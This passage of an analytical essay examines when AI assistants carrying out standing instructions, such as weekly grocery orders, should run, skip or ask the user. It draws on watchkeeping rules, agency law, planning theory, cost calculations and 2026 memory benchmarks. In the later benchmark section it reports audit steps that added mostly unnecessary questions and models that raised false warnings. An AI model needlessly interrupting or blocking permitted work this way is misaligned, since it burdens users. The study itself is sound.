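Ships' officers have more precise rules about when to ask. At night the master, or captain, usually sleeps while an officer keeps watch. The international watchkeeping code, part of the STCW treaty on seafarers' training, lists events that require the officer to notify the master immediately. These include poor visibility, worrying movements by other ships and difficulty in keeping course. The officer must also call if land or a navigation mark does not appear by the expected time or appears unexpectedly, in any other emergency, and whenever in doubt. Besides notifying the master, the officer must act immediately when the ship's safety requires it.

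The missing landmark is the most useful item for standing instructions, because it makes the absence of an expected event a reason to ask. Many relevant changes show up as absences, such as when a parent who usually adds something to the basket by Thursday has added nothing for three weeks, or a school that wrote every Monday has stopped writing. But an officer can only notice that a lighthouse hasn't appeared if someone has worked out in advance when it should come into view, and a grocery instruction doesn't include that kind of forecast.

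Masters add standing orders of their own, such as how close another ship may come before the officer must call, and the officers sign to confirm that they have read them. Many masters also write separate orders each evening for the coming night, covering a particular strait or a storm. These lapse by morning, so a temporary change doesn't have to alter the permanent orders. (Hospitals let some drug orders lapse automatically for a similar reason.)

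Under the code, the officer also stays responsible for navigation when the master walks onto the bridge, until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand this. Assistants could likewise distinguish between a user being present and a user reviewing an instruction. For example, a parent who opens the shopping app to add olive oil has not reviewed the instruction.

A ship's officer can justifiably wake the master over any doubt, because the master is a few metres away and a grounding can destroy the ship. That threshold doesn't carry over so easily to an assistant handling a grocery order, because few doubts about groceries are serious enough to wake a parent.

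### Orders that explain their purpose

The problem is harder for armies, because a unit may lose contact with its commander just when the plan stops making sense. US Army doctrine requires orders to include the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. When an order no longer fits the situation, subordinates are expected to use their initiative within that intent. If a unit is ordered to hold a bridge so that supplies can cross, but the bridge is already down, a unit leader who understands the purpose will look for another crossing and report the change.

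The grocery instruction usually doesn't include its purpose, and adding it would change what a delegate could reasonably do. "Order the usual groceries for four" gives a delegate little guidance on what to do when a child leaves home. "Make sure that everyone at home has food for the week" gives a delegate grounds to order for three, and to stop when nobody is at home.

Stating a purpose also carries a risk, because a delegate can use it to justify almost anything. Somebody told to keep the household fed might decide that a meal-kit subscription would do it better. Officers learn through years of shared training how much freedom their commander's intent gives them, and they also work within explicit limits. The German rule that a delegate should ask before departing from instructions can serve as such a limit when the principal can be reached, though a commander often can't be.

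### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Strictly speaking, the rules for human agents do not apply to software. A machine or computer program cannot be an agent under US law, even when it acts as an intermediary, according to Kleinberger's textbook (2011). The law has mostly treated programs as tools of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every US state, lets software form a contract for its user even if no human has reviewed what it did.

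Section 3.09 ends a human delegate's authority when the delegate should realise that the principal has changed course. If the assistant is merely a tool, it never had authority that could end, and the parent's machine has simply placed another order. The Section 3.09 rule, which best fits the problem of stale instructions, would then have to come from the assistant's design, the provider's contract with the user, or the rules that some AI developers write for their own models.

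A user might instead argue that the company behind the assistant is the agent. DeMott discusses a lawsuit against Priceline, a travel website where customers named the price they would pay for a hotel room. The site accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. Customers claimed that Priceline was their agent and had breached its duty of loyalty. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, largely because the customers had no control over how Priceline obtained the rooms. Users of AI assistants may have a somewhat stronger case because they can give new instructions at any point, but the company still controls the model and most of its settings.

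Liability is another difference. The Swiss and Austrian rules work partly because a delegate who departs from instructions without good reason has to pay for it, whereas an assistant has no money to lose. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, including gaps in knowledge between agent and user. Kolt doubts more broadly that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. The doubt about monitoring applies less to a weekly grocery order, which is slow, leaves a receipt and is easy to check, although somebody still has to check it.

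Legal texts also rely heavily on the delegate's common sense. The standard is what a reasonable person in the delegate's position would conclude, and a housekeeper who sees three plates on the table instead of four doesn't need a rule about it. An assistant doesn't see the table, but it may have access to records that few housekeepers have had, such as the parent's calendar, bank account and ten years of email.

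That access makes it hard to say when an assistant has "notice" of a change, and in every system described here, what is expected of a delegate depends a good deal on what the delegate knew or should have known. For example, an email about the child's university room might sit unopened in a connected inbox. If access alone counted as notice, the assistant would have to search everything before each run, which would use some of the user's budget and reduce their privacy. If only facts that the assistant had already linked to the groceries counted, a careless assistant would have fewer duties than a careful one. A reasonable middle course would be to count whatever the assistant has read for the run or keeps in its memory of the user, plus anything it could find with a quick check in an obvious place, such as the calendar for the delivery day.

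The legal rules assume that a delegate can usually reach the principal, except in emergencies or on long journeys. In scheduled runs the user is usually out of reach, because people set them up so that they don't have to be there. An assistant placing an order at 3 a.m. could truthfully say that it had no way to get permission, and the same would be true of most of its other runs. Under a rule like the Swiss one, it could then depart from its instructions nearly every night, as long as it felt sure the user would approve. A human delegate would usually wait until morning and ask, and an assistant can do the same when a delivery isn't due until the afternoon.

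## When is it worth reconsidering an instruction or asking the user?

People give standing instructions so that they can stop thinking about a task. A housekeeper who checked with the parent before every Friday order would rarely buy the wrong food, but the parent would still have to think about the shopping every week. A delegate therefore has to decide which doubts are worth raising. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on the closely related problem of when an agent should reconsider its own plans.

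### Why plans should be hard to reopen

In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman published the most influential account of when to reconsider a plan, and Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) summarises it. People plan ahead because they may not have time to deliberate later, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own other activities. Planning stops helping with either if they reconsider the plan at every step, so Bratman's default is to keep it. The same reasoning covers general policies, such as always wearing a seat belt. A standing instruction is much like a policy that somebody else carries out.

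New information doesn't always override this default. Someone who learns that a plan is impossible has to rethink it, but someone who learns of another reason for it doesn't. Many cases fall in between, such as Bratman's example of choosing the theatre over a piano concert and then finding that the theatre tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable. Rethinking is worthwhile only if it would change the decision and the improvement would outweigh the effort of rethinking and any disruption to other plans. It can therefore be reasonable to go to the theatre even if rethinking would have led to choosing the concert.

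People can't be sure that reconsidering a plan is worthwhile without doing it, so they mostly rely on habits. Bratman counts such a habit as reasonable if it serves them well enough over the long run. This test risks what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship", following a useful rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. To avoid this, Bratman applies the test only when a person doesn't stop to deliberate, though he conjectures that designers of artificial planners may not need that restriction. It seems worth keeping for standing instructions, because a habit of not checking can excuse an assistant that never came across the family's new address, but can hardly excuse one that has just read an email about the move.

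A software agent can apply this habit as a screening test. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent that ignores any option conflicting with its plans unless the option meets one of several preset conditions. Very broad conditions would make the agent reconsider constantly, while very narrow ones would make it miss important changes. The paper leaves the conditions for others to work out.

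Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that later proposals have been either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. Cariani suggests that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. A calendar entry reading "Lisbon" on the day of a grocery delivery would pass this test, because checking it is easy and holding the groceries could save most of their price. But the test would not prompt the assistant to reconsider if a child left home and nobody put it in the calendar.

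These designs are meant to save computation. A personal assistant also has to save the user's attention, which is usually scarcer. The assistant can reread a grocery instruction for pennies, but it often has to ask the parent to settle a doubt.

### When a commitment has lost its point

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's theory into formal logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. *Intentions in Time* (Goldman and Lang, 1993) lists the three grounds: the agent has achieved the goal, the goal is impossible, or the condition behind it no longer holds. It calls an agent's commitment "fanatical" if the agent recognises only the first two.

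A fanatical assistant, which drops an instruction only when the task is finished or impossible, would keep sending groceries to an empty house. The task is never finished, because the order repeats every week, and it isn't impossible, because the shop will still deliver. Only the third ground, that the reason for the instruction no longer holds, would stop the order, and an assistant can apply it only if it knows why the parent wanted the groceries.

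*Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes a setting closer to today's assistants, in which an agent adopts a goal at someone's request and keeps it until that person cancels it. The agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible, but may resume it if it learns that it was mistaken. An assistant following these rules could resume ordering after wrongly concluding that the shop no longer delivered to the family's street, but it would also keep ordering if the family moved in with relatives and forgot to cancel.

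Goldman and Lang also point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot express deadlines. This matters for a repeated task, because each run can expire while the instruction stays valid. For example, an assistant that misses Friday's order shouldn't necessarily place it on Tuesday, when the family may already have shopped.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that knows when to drop a goal still has to decide how often to check for changes. Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated robot and an unpredictable world to test strategies for this, and expected the best strategy to depend on the world (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed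 slowly relative to the agent, and cautious agents did comparatively better as the pace of change increased.

Schut and Wooldridge used a similar design in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). Their agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid and scored 10 points for each hole it reached. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted 240 to 960. Schut and Wooldridge varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time from zero to four steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and measured the score as a share of what the agent could have earned.

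When planning took no time, the bold agent outscored the cautious agent until the rate of change reached about 28, and the cautious agent scored higher beyond that. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell the most, because it made a new plan after every move.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which knew how fast holes appeared but not where. Before each move, it estimated how many new holes had appeared since it last deliberated, and divided the average distance to a point on the grid by that number. If its target was closer than the result, it kept going; otherwise it deliberated again. When planning took no time, this agent beat both of the others at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered sooner when planning was slow, because more could change while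 it was making a plan.

If a relevant change happens once in two years, about 104 grocery orders go by for each change, which seems to favor a bold agent. But a bold agent in Tileworld still reconsiders whenever it finishes a plan, which takes fewer than 20 moves on a grid of that size. A standing instruction has no last step, so an assistant that waited for one would never reconsider. An assistant also sees only part of a user's life, whereas Tileworld agents could see the whole grid.

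The adaptive agent is therefore a better model. It relied on how long ago it had last deliberated and how quickly things usually change, and an assistant could at least estimate both.

### Running, skipping or asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. Unlike Tileworld agents, which had nobody to ask, LookOut could ask the user. When a user opened a message, LookOut used what it had learned from about 1,000 earlier messages to estimate the chance that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, still presents this work as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

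Horvitz puts a value on each combination of what the software does and what the user wants, weights the values by their probabilities, and picks the option with the best average result. The same method works for a single run of a standing instruction, using four quantities:

- p is the chance that the instruction is stale.
- H is the harm of a stale run.
- B is the loss from skipping a run that the user wanted.
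- a is the cost of asking.

Running then costs pH on average, skipping costs (1 − p)B, and asking costs a, provided that the user answers correctly and in time.

Suppose the family may be away on Friday. If they are, most of a £112 delivery would spoil, so H is £90. If the assistant wrongly skips the order, the family has to buy a takeaway and make an extra trip to the shop, so B is £30. Reading and answering a message takes £2 worth of the parent's attention. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

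| Chance that the order is stale | Cost of running | Cost of skipping | Cost of asking | Best choice | Best choice if the parent is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.90 | £29.70 | £2 | Run | Run |
| 10% | £9.00 | £27.00 | £2 | Ask | Run |
| 25% | £22.50 | £22.50 | £2 | Ask | Run or skip |
| 50% | £45.00 | £15.00 | £2 | Ask | Skip |
| 95% | £85.50 | £1.50 | £2 | Skip | Skip |

The assistant should run the task without asking when pH is less than a, which means p is below a/H, or 2.2%. It should skip the task without asking when (1 − p)B is less than a, which means p is above 1 − a/B, or 93%. Between those two values, it should ask. If it can't reach the parent, it should skip the task when pH exceeds (1 − p)B, which means p is above B/(B + H), or 25%.

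Asking is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities because a question costs much less than either mistake. At p = 25%, where the choice between running and skipping is hardest, choosing without asking costs £22.50 on average, so the assistant should never ask if a question costs more than that.

The cost of asking also depends on timing. In Horvitz's account, software should be surer before interrupting someone who is concentrating on something else, because the interruption is more disruptive. If a message costs the parent £10 worth of sleep at 3 a.m., but only the usual £2 by breakfast, the assistant should ask at 3 a.m. only when p is above 11%.

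The calculation changes when only part of the instruction is out of date. Suppose a child may have left home, in which case an order for four would waste £9 of food. Skipping the order would cost about £30 even if the child had certainly left, because three people still need to eat, so the assistant should never skip it. If asking costs £2, the assistant should ask when the probability that the child has left is above £2/£9, or 22%, and otherwise place the order. If the parent is unreachable, it should buy for four, as a German housekeeper would probably have to.

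LookOut's task was easier in one respect, because its user was sitting at the screen. If the user ignored a question, LookOut disappeared without creating an appointment. But when a parent ignores a question about groceries, the assistant still has to decide whether to buy them.

### How often to check in

If a relevant change happens about once every two years, the chance that an instruction is stale rises by about 1 percentage point a week. Three weeks after the user last confirmed it, that chance is nearly 3%, which is above the 2.2% threshold for asking about the £90 delivery.

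But the single-run calculation undervalues a question, because the answer also protects later runs. Suppose instead that the assistant checks in every T weeks, at a cost of c each time, which comes to c/T per week. Relevant changes happen at a rate of λ per week and cost L per week until someone notices. A change is equally likely at any point between two check-ins, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 weeks on average and costs LT/2. The total cost per week is therefore

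c/T + λLT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T* = √(2c/(λL))

If asking costs £2 (c) and circumstances change once every 104 weeks on average, the best time between questions (T*) is about two weeks when an outdated order wastes £90 a week, and about seven weeks when it wastes £9. An assistant that considered only the next order would wait about six months in the £9 case, because the chance of a change takes that long to reach 22%, the point where the expected loss on one order equals the £2 cost of asking. It should ask much sooner because a correction in week seven also improves later orders.

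The interval between check-ins doesn't have to be exact. For the £90 loss, checking every two weeks costs about £1.86 a week, including the waste that the check-ins fail to prevent. Doubling the interval raises this by a quarter, to about £2.33. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the rate of change, an assistant that misjudges that rate by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by only a factor of two, which also adds a quarter to the cost.

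A more important assumption is that the user won't notice the problem without a check-in. A parent would probably notice the first £112 delivery to an empty house and cancel the order. In that case, each change costs £90 once, or about £0.87 a week spread over two years. Asking every two weeks, at £1 a week, would cost more than the problem.

The £9 of surplus food each week is different, because a busy family might overlook it for a year and waste £468. Two years of check-ins every seven weeks would cost about £61, again including the waste they fail to prevent. Routine check-ins are therefore most useful for small losses that nobody notices.

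The formula also assumes that changes are equally likely all year. Children tend to leave for university in the autumn, so an assistant should find more changes by asking in September than in March. In any month, the best time to ask is shortly before an order, while the parent can still change it.

### What the calculations leave out

Both calculations assume that the user reads and answers every question. If the parent answers only half of them in time, the assistant must choose between running and skipping without an answer for the other half. Asking, which costs £2, is then worthwhile only if an answer would save at least £4. The range in which asking is worthwhile narrows from 2.2–93% to about 4.4–87%, so questions remain useful even when many go unanswered.

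Approving questions without reading them does more damage. If the parent taps "yes" without looking 80% of the time, most stale orders go ahead anyway, and the average cost of asking rises from a to a + 0.8pH. The assistant should then ask only when p is between about 11% and 27%, and skip the order when p is higher. At p = 50%, for example, asking would cost £38 on average and skipping only £15. An assistant that learns how its user answers could therefore reasonably stop asking about doubtful orders and hold them instead.

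Questions also become more irritating as they accumulate. If the parent's irritation raises the cost of each one from £2 to £8, the best interval between check-ins doubles.

Both calculations treat an instruction as if it were the only one, so they don't account for the total number of questions. An assistant that checked every two weeks on each of the 50 schedules Gemini Spark allows would ask 25 questions a week. Each question might be worthwhile on its own, but the user would soon stop reading them. An assistant therefore needs a limit on questions across all its instructions, and should ask the ones whose answers are most likely to prevent a loss.

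The harm H may also fall on other people. Suppose an employee has an assistant send a weekly sales report to a colleague, who then leaves for a competitor. The employee may lose nothing if the report keeps going out, but the company could lose a lot. If H counted only the user's losses, the assistant would have little reason to ask. Including other people's losses gives it more reason, but doesn't settle whether a user may accept a risk on their behalf.

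Averages are also a poor guide to rare, irreversible harm. The calculation treats a certain loss of £90 as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £90,000, although the larger loss could ruin a family. If H is £90,000, the assistant should ask whenever p is above about 0.002%, but nobody can estimate a chance that small. It's more practical to consider which mistake the user can undo. The assistant can place a held grocery order on Saturday, but it can't undo an allergic reaction.

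Finally, the assistant needs a reasonable estimate of p. When the parent is reachable, an assistant that can't tell 20% from 60% should ask either way, so accuracy matters most near the 2.2% threshold. If the true chance is 10% and the assistant estimates 1%, it places the order at an average cost of £9, when asking would have cost £2. If the true chance is 1% and it estimates 10%, it spends £2 on a question, when placing the order would have cost £0.90 on average. The underestimate loses £7 and the overestimate £1.10, about a sixth as much, so an unsure assistant should lean towards asking, at least while the parent still reads its questions.

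## Can assistants tell that a user's circumstances have changed?

An assistant needs to estimate how likely it is that an instruction is out of date before choosing whether to run it, skip it or ask the user. A user who remembers to report a change can simply cancel the instruction. Otherwise, the assistant has to rely on indirect signs. Tests published in 2026 show that language models often act on old facts even when they have been given evidence of the change.

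### The available signals

| Signal | In the grocery example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Something the user says elsewhere | The parent asks what a student needs for a university room | The child doesn't leave for another month |
| Calendar and email | A flight to Lisbon on the day of the delivery | Only one parent is travelling |
| Failed or returned results | The driver brings the order back | Everyone was out for an hour |
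| Unread output | Six order confirmations sit unopened | The orders are fine, so nobody needs to read about them |
| Silence | The parent has added nothing to the basket for three weeks | It has been a busy month |
| The passing of time | The parent set up the order 14 months ago | Nothing has changed |

An assistant should weigh a signal by how much more likely it is when an instruction is out of date than when it still applies. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the family has moved out, and a returned delivery is ten times as likely if they have. One returned delivery then raises the chance to about 24%. An unopened confirmation raises it only to about 3.3% if the parent leaves confirmations unopened in 90% of normal weeks and would leave every one unopened after a move.

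Failed results are strong evidence that a user's circumstances have changed, but they appear only after a run has gone wrong, and many runs that follow outdated instructions never fail. Assistants can always check how much time has passed, without reading anyone's email, though this is weak evidence about any single instruction.

### What a scheduled run can see

A run may have none of these signals. Claude Cowork opens a separate session for each run. If a parent mentions on Tuesday that a child has left for university, this can affect Friday's grocery order only if the assistant saves the remark to memory and then retrieves it when working on the order. Either step can fail. *DyadMem* (2026) tested the long-term memory of 20 models. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stored only about 15% of what they should have.

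The assistant may also never hear about the change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *STALE* that people talk to assistants at scattered moments, usually because they need something, and that each message reveals only part of their situation. A parent could discuss a child's departure with relatives for weeks and never mention it to the assistant. Email and calendars fill some of the gaps, but an assistant that only has to fill a shopping basket has little reason to check them unless the instruction or the software requires it.

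### Testing models on indirect evidence

STALE, published by Chao and colleagues in May 2026, is the most direct test of this problem. It covers implicit conflict, their term for cases where new information makes an earlier belief about the user false without explicitly contradicting it. In their main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a leg broken while playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then plans the user's commute should not suggest the bike.

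The broken leg is an indirect, or "propagated", conflict, because a change in the user's health undermines a belief about their commute. In a "co-referential" conflict, both statements are about the same fact, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

STALE contains 200 scenarios of each kind, covering more than 100 everyday topics. Language models wrote the statements, and a member of the research team reviewed each scenario. The models then expanded both statements into conversations, which the researchers placed among 48 unrelated ones. The full history runs to about 150,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three queries, making 1,200 in total:

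- **A direct question** asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- **A request that presupposes the old fact** asks for help on the basis of it, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- **An open request** mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

In each pair of results below, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second is for indirect changes. The researchers built CUPMEM, a memory system, as a remedy.

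| System | Direct question | Request presupposing the old fact | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the plain models. When asked directly, it nearly always recognised that a fact had changed, but it usually went along with requests that assumed the old fact. Indirect changes were even harder to handle.

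Standing instructions most resemble requests that presuppose the old fact, on which the plain models did worst. "Order the usual groceries for four" presupposes that four people still live at home, and the assistant receives the same wording every week. An instruction that states its purpose, such as "make sure everyone at home has food for the week", is closer to an open request, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better. This suggests that wording might matter a good deal, but Chao and colleagues tested conversations, not scheduled runs. Their models also always had the new evidence somewhere in the history, which a scheduled run often won't.

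### How far to trust the scores

The conversations are synthetic, and each contains a single change, whereas real circumstances can change gradually or several at a time. Some of the intended inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user may have been on holiday.

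A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 95.8% of 240 responses. In eight of its ten errors, it rejected an answer that the humans accepted. On open requests it rejected one in six acceptable answers, so the true scores on those requests may be somewhat higher.

A bigger limitation for standing instructions is that every scenario in STALE contains a real change. A model that treated every fact about the user as possibly outdated could do well on the direct questions, because the marking scheme accepts answers that say the old fact may no longer hold. STALE therefore measures whether models miss changes, but not whether they interrupt users needlessly.

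### Why a stored fact doesn't change the answer

Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested, to find out where it failed. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions and presupposing requests. When it had retrieved that evidence, it still answered 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the presupposing requests incorrectly.

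LightMem's errors began when it stored the new fact. It recalled the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Both facts then stayed in memory, and the wording of the next request largely determined which came up first. For example, one user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the system correctly answered that the user had moved. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

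These percentages describe one memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, but other papers besides *STALE* report the same pattern. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated memory even when the current context contains the right answer. In a milder example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent recommends suitable ones but ties them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms.

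### Sorting out old facts when new ones arrive

CUPMEM tries to resolve the conflict as soon as the new fact comes in, before anyone makes a request that depends on it. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts statements about the user's current situation from a new conversation and files them under ten areas of life, such as health or transport.
2. It compares each statement with existing entries on the same subject, and adds, refines or replaces entries as needed.
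3. It searches for older entries elsewhere that the change might affect. A broken leg belongs under health, for example, but it also prompts a search of the user's travel routines.
4. A language model decides whether each old entry still holds, has a replacement or is stale. If the old entry is no longer safe to rely on but nothing has clearly replaced it, CUPMEM marks the current fact as unknown. Stale entries go into an archive, so the system still has them as history.
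5. When a request arrives, CUPMEM works out what the request presupposes, checks this against the markings, and answers only from entries that are still active.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and from requests that presupposed an old fact. On open requests, it adapted its answer in only 32% of the same-fact cases and 43% of the indirect ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. This is probably because an open request contains no false premise to block, so the model has to connect the request to the user's changed circumstances itself.

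CUPMEM's strength is useful for the Friday groceries, provided that the software checks whether the stored instruction's premises still hold before acting on it. Updating the assistant's memory doesn't help if the scheduler still sends the shop an order "for four". CUPMEM also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and its fixed list of subjects may not cover everything an instruction depends on.

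Archiving old entries is safer than deleting them. *DyadMem* found that when models updated their memories, open-weight models were wrong in about 84% of the deletions they proposed, and proprietary models in 78%. Larger models weren't consistently better. An assistant that cancelled standing instructions with similar accuracy would cancel about four valid ones for every stale one.

### Results on newer models

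Newer models have replaced the ones in the original STALE tests. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It scored 39.5% working from retrieved excerpts and 73.6% after an added audit step. The 39.5% score doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini had the whole history to read. Sun and He's search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios, partly because news of a life event often shares no words with the fact it makes outdated.

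Sun and He's audit starts after the model has drafted an answer. For each fact about the user that has changed, it tests whether the draft fits the current version. Checking only what the draft says would miss many errors, because an answer can depend on an old belief without stating it, as a weekend plan full of Seattle restaurants does when the user has moved away. When GPT-5.5 checked only what drafts said, it found the outdated assumption in every answer to requests that presupposed it, but in only 38% of answers to open requests.

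On a separate set of cases, most of which contained no change, the audit added a question for the user to 162 answers, and three judge models rated between 56% and 94% of these questions unnecessary. Sun and He then tried a version that corrected answers but never added questions. It still scored 72.3%, and the share of answers it rewrote when nothing had changed fell from 80% to 3%. Most of the audit's questions evidently added little, though an assistant that never asks is risky when it is about to spend money.

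*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted STALE's indirect changes to a situation in which an agent rejoins a team after an absence. CUPMEM scored 80.6% on a small subset, using about two million tokens per episode. The set-up is too different to compare this score with the original ones, but the token use shows that a thorough check can cost more than most people would pay before every grocery order.

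Preferences can go out of date too. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models six months of simulated conversation with a user and asked which of five replies suited the user now. When a life event had changed the user's preference, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference. Every model chose that reply more often than it would have if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so the scores understate ordinary performance. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

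Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to study how often preferences change. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of 470 events substantially shifted two or more of the six. The events were mostly new experiences that people had chosen, so a bereavement or a divorce might change more. Even so, an assistant that rewrote a user's instructions after every life event would usually be wrong.

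### Do models register that time has passed?

A language model does nothing between messages, so it has to infer from its input how long it has been idle, as *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains. Unless the software supplies dates, the model can't distinguish a run 14 months after the parent wrote the grocery instruction from one in the first week.

Timestamps help assistants less than one might expect. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents look something up again when they should. For example, an agent should recheck a share price after an hour, but not the radius of the Earth. The study varied the time gap before the user's last question and compared the agents' choices with people's. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing scores 50%.

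Newer models are good at calculating elapsed time but often don't use the result. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on everyday rules with time limits. In one case, a patient due for sedation at 11:30 must stop drinking two hours earlier. At 10:05 the patient asks whether big gulps or steady sips are better, and the model Kimi K3 recommends steady sips. Asked directly how much time had passed, the models were right 92.4% of the time, but they caught only 30.5% of the cases in which the user was breaking a rule. In matched cases, their success rate fell from 36.1% with a timestamp on each message to 18.6% with only the current time and the time of the earlier event. Chat products apparently give their models no more than those two times, and often less.

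Claude Opus 5 did much better than the rest, catching 84.9% of violations, but it gave false warnings in 7% of the cases where the user was within the rules. If an assistant were equally accurate about standing instructions and 1% of runs were stale, then in 1,000 runs it would catch eight or nine of the ten stale ones and raise about 69 false alarms. Only about one warning in nine would be right. The false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, because the test deliberately included many cases just inside the limit.

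In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants by changing only the date. A user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and the assistant keeps notes on how to prepare. The user later asks how to spend the evening. When the appointment was at least a month in the past, the models usually checked the clock, but in 42 of 92 cases they still treated the appointment as upcoming. Across several versions of the test, 116 of 346 responses noted in their reasoning that the date had passed, then advised the user to prepare for the appointment anyway. The models made no fewer errors after four months than after one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 cases, while the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21.

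The error disappeared when the software reported that the appointment date had passed. But about half of the responses in those cases implied that the appointment had taken place, although nothing in the record showed that it had. The user could have missed or moved it. Likewise, the start of a university term doesn't prove that a child has left home.

Software could easily do the same for a standing instruction that has an end date. If the instruction has no end date, the software can show only how old it is and when the user last confirmed it. The assistant can infer from this that a change has become more likely, but not what has changed.

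### The privacy cost of looking

The most important changes in a user's circumstances are often the most private. To notice an illness, a pregnancy, a separation or a death, an assistant may have to read medical appointments, messages between spouses or letters from a solicitor, and draw conclusions the user never asked for.

There is a reasonable case for assistants to look for signs that a user's circumstances have changed. A user who has connected an inbox has already let the assistant read it, and may expect it to notice an obvious problem. Looking also helps most when the user can't report the change, as in Pia Farrenkopf's case. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) argues that inferring a life event from someone's searches or purchases is not in itself a privacy violation, because personalisation depends on such inferences. Its greater concern is with systems that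 access more than a task needs or reuse information that someone shared for a different purpose.

The first objection to having assistants detect such changes is how much they would learn about users. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a language model drew inferences about study participants from data on their phones. Medical conditions featured in 8.5% of the inferences and mental health conditions in 2.6%. Some inferences were wrong, and others revealed information about friends or relatives, who had not agreed to take part. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) warns against treating such inferences as authoritative just because an AI system produced them. Sun and He add that putting a sensitive inference into words can entrench a mistake, so users need a way to correct or delete it.

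An assistant's actions can also reveal what it has inferred. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five leading models on 950 cases built from ten assistant tasks. The models added personal details that could let the recipient infer something sensitive that no message stated. Similarly, if an assistant worked out that a user was pregnant and quietly removed the wine and soft cheese from a grocery order, anyone who shares the shopping account might guess the news before the user had told them.

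A search of the whole inbox before every run is hard to justify when the likely loss is £9 of surplus food. It is easier to justify for an instruction that could drain a dead person's savings, but the user should still make that choice in advance. Several narrower approaches would catch some changes at less cost to privacy:

- **Check only the conditions the user has named.** A parent could say "order for four, but check our calendar for that Friday first", and the assistant would then read one day of one calendar.
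- **Use only signals from the task itself.** Returned deliveries, unopened confirmations and the age of the instruction don't require access to anything else.
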